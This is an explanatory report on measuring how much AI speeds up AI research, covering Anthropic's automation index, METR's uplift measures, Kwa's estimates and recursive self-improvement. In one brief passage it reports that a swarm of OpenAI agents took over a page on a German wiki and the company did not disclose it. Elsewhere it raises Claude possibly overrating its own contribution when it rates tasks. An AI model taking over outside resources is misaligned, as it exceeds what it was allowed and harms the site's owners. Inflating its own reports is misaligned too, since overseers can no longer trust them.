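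The ratings also involve considerable judgment. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude seems to be no worse a rater than a typical employee, but the low agreement among employees suggests that the levels are hard to tell apart, and the headline figure depends on one boundary, between AL3 and AL4.

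Random mistakes at that boundary would not cancel out, because far more of the work is just below it than above it. Suppose the true shares were 70% at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and raters put one task in ten on the wrong side. They would move 7% of the work up and 2% down, so the index would show 25% at AL4. Mistakes on this scale can't explain the whole rise, because the same error rate would have put February's figure above 1% unless less than a tenth of the work was then at AL3. The rise is probably real, but it is hard to say whether August's true figure was 20% or 26%.

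A consistent bias in Claude's ratings would be harder to detect. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic names the use of AI to evaluate AI's work as a risk, along with the lack of standard methods. If Claude overrates its own contribution, every month's figure is too high. If Anthropic changed the Claude model that does the ratings partway through, some of the rise might come from that change.

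Epoch AI has used the scale to rate frontier laboratories in general, based on its own best guesses. In Globaia's account of those ratings, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code, while choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and dividing up computing power remain at AL1. An average over hundreds of tasks can rise a lot while those decisions stay at AL1. The list of tasks may also go out of date. Epoch AI notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, for example without writing the memos that people need.

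By mid-November 2026, the latest month Globaia had for the index was still August. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic offers some outside support for the absence of AL5. It found that the speedup there came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

### An outside test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. No laboratory had chosen the questions, and the agents could not have learned the answers in training because the papers were unpublished. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6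 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer harshly. But the results fit what the laboratories report. Agents do very well when a timer or a score defines success, as in Anthropic's training-code test. In Kirgis's study, where experts judged the quality of the research, the agents failed although they could do all the practical work. Much of what the laboratories count, including lines merged, hours run and experiments started, measures practical work.

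### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the tools whose effects they report, and they can choose which measures to publish and when. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach* (2026), a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in AI. The previous autumn, OpenAI had also set itself the goal of building its research intern by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) noted that it met this goal according to its own metrics.

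Anthropic also has a reason to report less acceleration than it sees, because a doubling of research pace would trigger commitments under its policy. Its February 2026 risk report included a section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

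A single disputed assumption can give a company a lot of room to reach an answer that suits it. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research thinks an uplift of about 5x would be enough. Depending on which estimate is used, the same staff survey can place the company far below its threshold or fairly close to it.

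These two incentives affect different figures. No policy imposes duties based on a share of code or a number of agent hours, so a laboratory can publish an impressive one without triggering any. The pace of research can trigger such duties, and until November Anthropic was most cautious about this figure. It then said it might soon meet its threshold, which goes against the incentive to understate, but investors reading the stock-listing filing could take the statement as a warning or as a sales pitch.

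The laboratories published caveats that companies trying only to impress would probably have left out, which makes some exaggeration less likely. Anthropic said that its eightfold figure overstated productivity, published the test on which its models did badly, and warned readers not to treat 52x as a real training speedup. OpenAI disclosed how often people had to step in.

Toner and colleagues describe public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. The omissions can be serious. Fortune reported that, days before the research intern announcement, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's autumn report, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

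OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. *Anthropic Says Claude 'Leads' 26 Percent Of Its AI R&D Work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that other laboratories could reproduce its index and outsiders could validate it. For now, Google reports a share of code, OpenAI reports agent hours and Anthropic reports automation levels, so nobody can say which company AI has helped most. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of tasks. If it also rated the automation of those tasks from 0 to 5, and outside raters scored a sample at both OpenAI and Anthropic, their figures could at least be compared.

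## Which tasks and which outputs are counted

The laboratories' figures are hard to compare, as are those from trials and surveys. AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, and people then do more of the tasks that have become quick. An estimate of uplift therefore depends on whether it covers the work people did before they had AI or the work they do now, and two careful estimates for the same person can differ by nearly a factor of two.

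### METR's three measures

METR explained the problem in a May 2026 note. It defines "old tasks" as what a person would do on a typical day without AI, such as an average workday in 2021. "New tasks" are what she does on a typical day with AI available, whether or not she uses it for each one. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the note's mathematical companion, gives exact definitions. In the formulas below, x is the number of times she does each task, t is the hours the task takes, and u is the value of everything she gets done. A subscript 0 means before AI and 1 means with AI, and the sums run over all her tasks.

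| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | How many times faster she could do her old tasks with AI | Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀ |
| Uplift in value | How many times more valuable her new tasks are than her old ones, for the same hours | u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀) |
| Uplift on new tasks | How many times longer her new tasks would take without AI | Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁ |

In METR's example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, both before and after she gets AI. Each document or pull request takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so she still writes four documents a day and goes from four pull requests to eight.

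| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or +33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 + 8 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or +50% |

To calculate the uplift in value, METR has to assume what the work is worth. It supposes that the value of a day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so a day with no documents would be worth nothing. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%. The formula also explains why she splits her day equally. If she spent three hours on documents and five on pull requests, she would finish three documents and ten pull requests, worth only √30 = 5.48.

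The three figures come out in this order for the general reason that the engineer chooses the most valuable mix of work she can finish in a day. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours, so in a full day she could do a third more of each, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33. She chose four documents and eight pull requests because they are worth more, so her gain in value must be at least 33%. Without AI, her new tasks would take 12 hours, so in a full day she could have done two thirds of them, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77. She chose four of each, worth 4, so her old day was worth at least two thirds of her new one, and her gain in value can be at most 50%.

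The argument works for any number of tasks, but only if the person chooses the most valuable mix of tasks she can and doing a third more of everything makes her work a third more valuable. Suppose instead that extra work is worth less and less, and the value of a day is the square root of METR's figure. The old day is then worth 2 and the new one 2.38, a gain of only 19%, which is below the uplift on old tasks. Comparing hours avoids this problem. Without AI, the engineer would need 11.3 hours to produce work as valuable as her new day's, which is 41% more than eight hours, whichever scale she uses to measure value. METR's survey uses this kind of comparison in its question about months of work.

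The three measures differ only because the mix of tasks changes. If every pull request needed exactly one document, the engineer would use AI to write 5.33 of each, and all three measures would be 33%.

The gaps grow when AI speeds up one kind of work far more than another. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document still takes an hour. The value formula is the same, so the engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work. Her daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI to four of each with it.

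| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | (4 + 0.8 × 5) ÷ (4 + 0.8 × 1) = 8 ÷ 4.8 | +67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) = 4 ÷ 1.79 | +124% |
| New tasks | (4 + 4 × 5) ÷ (4 + 4 × 1) = 24 ÷ 8 | +200% |

If asked how much faster AI makes her, this engineer could honestly answer 1.67x or 3x, depending on which tasks she had in mind. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would make their answers higher than their gain in value.

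### Cadillac tasks

The measures differ most when AI reduces the effort of a task so much that people take on work they would never have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from Cunningham's unfinished draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, instead of making all cars cheaper. A Toyota driver who switches to a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price, because she never thought the Cadillac was worth that much extra.

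Suppose a developer has ideas for five small tools, which would be worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 hours of her time. Each would take 100 hours to build by hand, so she doesn't build any. With an agent, each takes one hour, and she builds all five. She gains 25 hours, which is the 30 hours the tools are worth minus the five she spent. Comparing those five hours with the 500 the tools would have taken by hand gives a saving of 495 hours, which overstates her gain. Uplift measured only on the tasks she did before she had the agent would leave out the gain, because she built no tools then.

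Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the overstatement can be arbitrarily large. One of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain in productivity. But he had built almost no apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the work they used to take. They suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

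This reasoning shows only that a job nobody did by hand was worth less than the time it would have taken, and it could still have been worth a lot. If each of the developer's five tools were worth 99 hours to her, she would have behaved the same way, and her gain would have been 490 hours instead of 25. The personal-apps example has stronger evidence, because earlier tools, Cursor and Claude Opus 4, had already made apps easier to build and he still didn't think they were worth the effort. Each time a task gets easier and someone still declines it, the most it could be worth to them falls.

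Cunningham proposes an experiment based on the same principle. Researchers could add a small artificial delay to each task, such as five minutes of the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and see how people's choice of tasks changes. He also suggests having people list all their tasks and mark which ones they would do without AI.

Kwa gives examples from METR's staff, who have used AI to chart how a project's tasks depend on one another and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. He argues that such work must have some value, because people choose to spend an hour on it when they could have spent that hour writing important code by hand. If the agent does in that hour what would take 25 hours by hand, the result must be worth at least one hour of important code, or 4% of the value of 25 such hours. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25x speedup on these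 jobs, so he takes 4% as the minimum.

There is little evidence on how common Cadillac tasks are. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), one employee judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. If that work was worth nothing, this employee's speedup as calculated from the transcripts would be nearly twice the true one. In 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated a lower share of such work, 27%.

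Epoch AI found signs of the same thing in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used language models to estimate how long an engineer would have needed to write each pull request by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of code on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have written that much by hand in a day, so without AI some of it would have come later or not at all.

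### Estimates from Claude conversations

The choice of tasks also affects estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations with the chatbot would have taken a professional without AI, and how long the users had spent on them. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory, who wrote the paper, matched the conversations to O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of US wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They calculated that US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted current AI over ten years.

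METR restates this as a single gain of around 17%. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes that work five times as fast. The gain is roughly the share of work times the natural logarithm of the speedup, or 0.11 × ln(5). This relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard economic result that is exact only for small improvements. Applying it to a fivefold speedup amounts to assuming that people still spend the same share of their time on each task.

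Cunningham calculated how much that assumption matters when 10% of working time goes to tasks that AI makes five times as fast.

| How easily people replace other work with the faster tasks | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.7% | 40% |
| Enough to keep shares of time constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily (an elasticity of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

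In the top row, if the tasks took 10 of every 100 hours before AI, the same work now takes 90 + 2 = 92 hours, a gain of 8.7%. If they take 10 of every 100 hours now, the same work would have taken 90 + 50 = 140 hours without AI, a gain of 40%.

METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is too high, even though they used the mix of work from before AI, which might seem likely to make it too low. METR's reason is that O\*NET's tasks are broad and people may use Claude only for the parts of them that it does well. Suppose an assistant spends ten hours a week preparing letters and memos, which O\*NET counts as one task. She spends eight hours on delicate letters that Claude can't help with, and the other two on two routine memos, which she can write five times as fast with Claude. With Claude, she still spends eight hours on letters and two on memos, but she writes ten memos instead of two. Her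 conversations with Claude all show a fivefold speedup, so the calculation treats all ten hours as five times as productive. But her old work would take 8.4 hours with Claude instead of ten, so it is only 1.19 times as fast.

METR raises the same objection to *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues. The report gives upper and lower bounds under different assumptions about how people shift between tasks, but it still assumes that every piece of work within an O\*NET task gets the same speedup.

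Tamkin and McCrory also acknowledge that they could not see the time people spent checking or improving Claude's work after the conversation, and that earlier randomized trials had mostly found smaller savings. Claude's time estimates are imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Some of Tamkin and McCrory's assumptions make their own estimate too low, because they allow for no improvement in AI over the decade.

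### When the ordering fails

METR's ordering applies to someone who knows how much AI helps with each task and divides her time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them, and such a mistake can reverse the order.

Suppose the engineer with the eight-hour day believes that AI makes pull requests much faster, when in fact each one takes 72 minutes with AI instead of 60. She moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests and finishes two documents and five pull requests.

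| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 ÷ (4 + 4.8) | −9% |
| New tasks | (2 + 5) ÷ 8 | −12.5% |
| Value | √(2 × 5) ÷ √(4 × 4) | −21% |

Her uplift on new tasks is now lower than her uplift on old tasks. The value of her work has fallen by more than either measure shows, because both measure time and don't count the value lost when she spends her day on the wrong things.

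People may also use AI for reasons other than today's output. An engineer might give an agent a job she could do faster herself, to learn what it can do. This lowers her measured uplift now but may raise it later. Employers can also distort the choice of tasks. The firm that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests gave them a reason to prefer work that produces many pull requests, regardless of its value.

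METR adds that there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks. Someone who treats "writing pull requests" as one task will calculate a different uplift from someone who separates small fixes from major changes, even with the same records.

### 187 signs of productivity

Researchers have not agreed on what to count. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants published since 2023. They found 187 different "markers", meaning measurements or interview findings that researchers treated as signs of productivity or of something closely related, such as satisfaction. A typical paper used about five.

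Even papers with the same marker often can't be compared. Some researchers timed developers' tasks, others asked developers to rate the time saved on a scale, and others relied on interviews. Wittig and colleagues could usually tell whether time had gone up or down, but they couldn't compare the size of the change. Their warning about such comparisons also applies to measures that look almost identical, such as the time until a colleague approves a pull request and the time until it is merged.

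Of the 167 results they classified, 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral. The rest were mixed.

| Type of evidence | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people perceived | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measurements | 55% | 30% | 14% |

This is consistent with people overestimating their gains, but it is weak evidence that they do. Several results can come from one paper, and the perceptions and measurements often come from different people using different tools. Question wording may also matter. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity might mean that it slowed her down or made no difference, so some questionnaires can't clearly record a loss.

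Wittig and colleagues also collected the factors that researchers used to explain their results, such as developers' experience or the difficulty of the task. They found 44, but a typical paper discussed only one. The paper on METR's first trial discussed 21 that appear in no other paper in the review.

### How much disagreement remains

Sorting the main results by what they count makes some of the conflict disappear.

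| Evidence | What it counts | Nearest measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time on tasks developers already planned | Old tasks | 19% longer |
| METR's trial from August 2025 | Time on tasks developers were willing to submit | Between old and new tasks | 18% less (returning developers), 4% less (new ones), neither clearly different from zero |
| Peng and colleagues; Paradis and colleagues | Time on one task set by researchers | None | 56% less; about 21% less |
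| Cui and colleagues; Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Pull requests | None | 26% more; 24% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Published releases | None, but closer to value than code is | About 30% more |
| METR's transcripts | Time on tasks done with Claude Code | New tasks, without those done by hand | 1.5x to 13x |
| Anthropic's conversations | Speedups on new tasks, weighted by old jobs | A mixture of old and new | About 17% |
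| METR's survey, speed | People's estimates of time saved | New tasks | 3x |
| METR's survey, value | People's estimates of the worth of their work | Value | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | People's estimates of their productivity | Probably new tasks | 1.5x in 2025, about 4x in 2026 |
| Anthropic's merged code | Lines per engineer | None | 8x |
| OpenAI's agent hours | Hours that agents run | None | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
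| Anthropic's automation index | Share of work that Claude leads | None | 26% |

METR's first trial falls under old tasks because the developers don't seem to have changed which tasks they did in response to AI. METR says the tasks in both trials may still be somewhere between the old and new mixes, because developers chose them knowing they would have AI for about half.

The laboratories' counts of code, agent hours and automated tasks don't contradict the trials, because the counts don't estimate how much more a person gets done. In the survey, the same people gave much lower answers about value than about speed, which shows how much the definition of uplift matters. That gap is about what one would expect from METR's second example, where the uplift is 3x on new tasks and 2.24x in value, with a few Cadillac tasks added.

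Developers in the first trial believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Differences in definitions can't explain this error, because their estimates and METR's timings covered the same tasks.

Better tools probably account for some of the difference between early and later results. For developers who took part in both METR trials, the estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time to 18% less, which would mean that AI's effect on their speed had improved by a factor of about 1.45. But the cut in pay, the withheld tasks and a good deal of chance also affected that comparison.

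If the people in METR's 2026 survey overestimated their gains as much as the developers of 2025 did, the survey would agree with the trial that began in August 2025. As a rough correction, dividing the survey's value estimates by 1.5 gives about 0.9x to 1.3x. The trial's estimates, expressed the same way, are 1.04x for new recruits and 1.22x for returning developers.

The assumption may well be wrong, because the survey covered academics and founders as well as programmers, and METR's later trial probably missed the largest gains. With AI, the typical technical worker's output in early 2026 was worth up to twice as much if the survey respondents were right, and perhaps a fifth more if they overestimated AI's effect as much as the developers of 2025 did. Merged pull requests rose 24% among people at Microsoft who adopted agents, which is closer to the lower figure, but that rise came on top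 of whatever they had already gained from Copilot.

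## From more code to faster AI research

Most measurements so far concern software development. To estimate the pace of AI research from them, we also need to know how much more a researcher achieves when she produces more code, and how much faster a laboratory progresses when its researchers achieve more. In July 2026 Kwa worked through both questions, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

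### What eight times the code implies

Kwa imagines a researcher who, before AI, spent half her time on code and half on other work, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. He assumes that the value of her research is the square root of the product of the two kinds of work, the same rule METR applied to its engineer's documents and pull requests. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so if she now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, the value of her research rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

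Amdahl's law would give her at most 2x, because it treats the other work needed for each piece of research as fixed. Kwa's rule lets extra code make up for some of that work. For instance, she might run five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

The elasticity of substitution, which also appeared in Demirer and colleagues' model of software releases, determines how much other work the extra code can replace. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, while butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write code. With an elasticity of 1, the researcher writes twice as much code for each unit of other work, so she still spends half her time coding. She spends less of her time coding if the elasticity is lower, and more if it is higher.

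Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of values. Each row of the table shows what must be true if code output rose eightfold.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
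| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have cut their coding time, so only a very large speedup could explain eight times the code, and that speedup frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output, but each extra line is worth more. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

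The offsetting is partly luck, because it works best when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. If Anthropic's output had risen 20-fold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4x to 6.0x.

The share of time that researchers used to spend on code matters much more. The same formula gives 2x if that share is a third and 4.3x if it is 70%. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

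AI probably also speeds up writing routine code, such as a plotting script, more than writing code in which a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa therefore split code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If 70% of coding time before AI went on low-stakes code, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 13.8x for low-stakes code and 2.4x for high-stakes code. Much of the extra code is then low-stakes, so eight times as many lines are worth about 5.7 times as much, and the uplift is √5.7, or 2.39x. Varying the 70% between 30% and 90% gives uplifts from 2.66x down to 2.33x.

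### Whether the extra code is worth as much

All of these figures treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa checked this against METR's first trial, in which ten developers had completed issues both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was available (95% confidence interval). Dividing by a central value of 1.83x, which he calls sketchy, reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4x. The version with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

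Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by more than about 2x, because a switch from human to AI authors can't explain much of the growth since late 2025. AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times and later eight times the old level. Even if the entire first rise to 2.5x were wordiness, real output would have grown 3.2-fold since, and the simple formula would still give 1.8x. But Kwa also notes that people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, which would let it become more bloated.

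Some of the extra code also has little value, such as the code for Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because they take so little effort with AI. Kwa's model partly accounts for this by assuming that each additional piece of code adds less value than the one before. He would lower the estimate further only if researchers produce more low-value code than the model predicts.

They might do so if they spend their time badly. Suppose a researcher enjoys directing agents so much that she raises her coding time from half her week to three quarters. Her code output rises eightfold, but her other work falls by half, so her uplift is √(8 × 0.5), or 2x, not 2.83x. We couldn't tell from her hours alone whether this was a mistake, because a researcher for whom code really is a good substitute for other work would make the same shift. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as AI gets better, whereas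 wordiness inflates the count by a more constant factor.

Using an average can also overstate the uplift. Anthropic's figure is total code divided by the number of people who merged any in the previous twelve months. Suppose ten researchers used to write equal amounts of code, and now nine write three times as much and one writes 53 times as much. Their average output has risen eightfold, for which the formula gives an uplift of 2.8x. Applied to each researcher separately, the formula gives 1.73x for nine of them and 7.28x for the tenth, an average of 2.3x.

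Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. He argues that the true figure could be below 2x only if at least one of these problems were very large and AI also helped little with the rest of research. If AI sped up other work by 1.3x, his first estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

His colleague Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Real output would then have risen only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6x. He also worries more than Kwa does about who counts as a contributor. Redwood Research, writing about Claude Mythos Preview, guessed 1.55x with low confidence. Several moderate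 corrections can bring Kwa's estimate down to that level, so the eightfold figure supports a range of about 1.5x to 3x better than any single number.

### From one researcher to the whole laboratory

Researchers who work faster still have to share their lab's computers, so Kwa uses Redwood Research's formula, which multiplies staff speed to the power 0.55 by computing power to the power 0.45. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If only staff speed rises, by 2.83x, research goes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77x as fast. Doubling research speed would take a staff uplift of about 3.5x. Kwa therefore considers his estimate compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short of" a doubling.

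These figures leave out the third of AI progress that Redwood Research attributes to larger training runs. With that included, a 2.83x uplift would make Anthropic's AI improve 1.5x as fast overall, and doubling the overall pace would take the 5.3x uplift given earlier. Redwood Research believes the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require an uplift of about 8x.

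Kwa doesn't find 1.77x reassuring, because computing power is growing too. He estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by itself makes research 1.6x as fast each year. If Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold over two years while its researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research effort would be 5.1 times as high, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. AI would account for only a factor of two of that, so a threshold based only on AI's contribution would only just have been reached.

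### Whether labor can replace computing power

The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research's alternatives of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor change the result a lot. The formula also has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and computing power, so with enough labor, research could go arbitrarily fast on today's computers. The table's last two rows keep the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but change the elasticity.

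| Assumption | Research progress with a 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double research progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labor exponent 0.3 | 1.37x | 10x |
| Labor exponent 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x |
| Labor exponent 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x |
| Labor a poor substitute for computing power (elasticity 0.5) | 1.55x | 11x |
| Labor a good substitute for computing power (elasticity 2) | 1.89x | 3.1x |

With a labor exponent of 0.7, Kwa's first estimate of the uplift would mean that AI has already doubled Anthropic's research progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could make research only 2.2x as fast, because experiments would limit its speed. That ceiling assumes that staff and computers are in balance today. Extra labor will help more if laboratories have more computers than their researchers can use well, and less if researchers already wait for computers.

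In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, partly because they find this plausible and partly because it simplifies their forecast. On that assumption, making researchers faster doesn't change the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by fitting two versions of a formula like those in the table to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

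The exponent can also be estimated from spending. If a laboratory divides its money efficiently, the exponent on each input should equal that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, Kwa's 2.83x uplift would make research only 1.4x as fast, and doubling the pace of research would take an 8x uplift. But the budget share reflects the gain from hiring more people. According to Redwood Research, making the same people faster is worth more, so the exponent in Kwa's calculation should be higher than the budget share.

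Laboratories could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### When AI progress would feed itself

All of this describes a single gain from today's tools. A larger worry is that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. METR notes that some people call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people or for growth that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power.

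One approach starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as laboratories need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. By one measure, the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700. In Jones's model, the yearly improvement depends on how many researchers there are and how efficient the algorithms already are.

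If efficiency doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, its percentage growth rate rises only if the amount gained each year more than doubles. If that amount less than doubles, the growth rate falls and each further doubling takes longer. Studies of farming, semiconductors and other industries have found that the growth rate falls, so steady growth has required ever more researchers.

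AI adds a second way for past progress to affect future progress, because more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements. Suppose efficiency is growing 50% a year. When it doubles, the yearly improvement must also double to keep growth at 50%. If earlier discoveries make that improvement 1.3x as large and better AI makes it another 1.2x as large, the total is only 1.56x, and growth slows to 39% a year. If better AI contributed 1.7x instead, the total would be 2.21x and growth would speed up to 55%. Even AI that did all the research would not guarantee explosive growth, since the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI improved.

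To see which case applies, Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates of two quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency has about tripled every year, and so have staff numbers and the computing power for experiments. Holding growth steady has therefore taken a doubling of research effort for each doubling of efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

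For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported by the end, which comes to 9% per point. They think 4x is very likely too high, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x would give about 6%.

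The gap between 9% and 15% depends on which estimate of yearly efficiency growth is used. The 15% figure uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. They also cite a newer estimate of tenfold growth a year across all stages. Using that estimate would lower the required gain to about 7% per point, and 9% would then be enough. However, researcher uplift overstates the gain in research effort, because effort also includes computing power.

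A 16-point average can also hide a recent change. If uplift was 1.2x after the first eight points and 4x after all 16, the last eight added about 16% each, just above the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a later note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

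An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI becomes very good at improving one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original, and even unlimited improvement leaves 50%, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other stage. Some efficiency gains may depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly at larger scale, a laboratory with a fixed supply of computing power would gain less from them.

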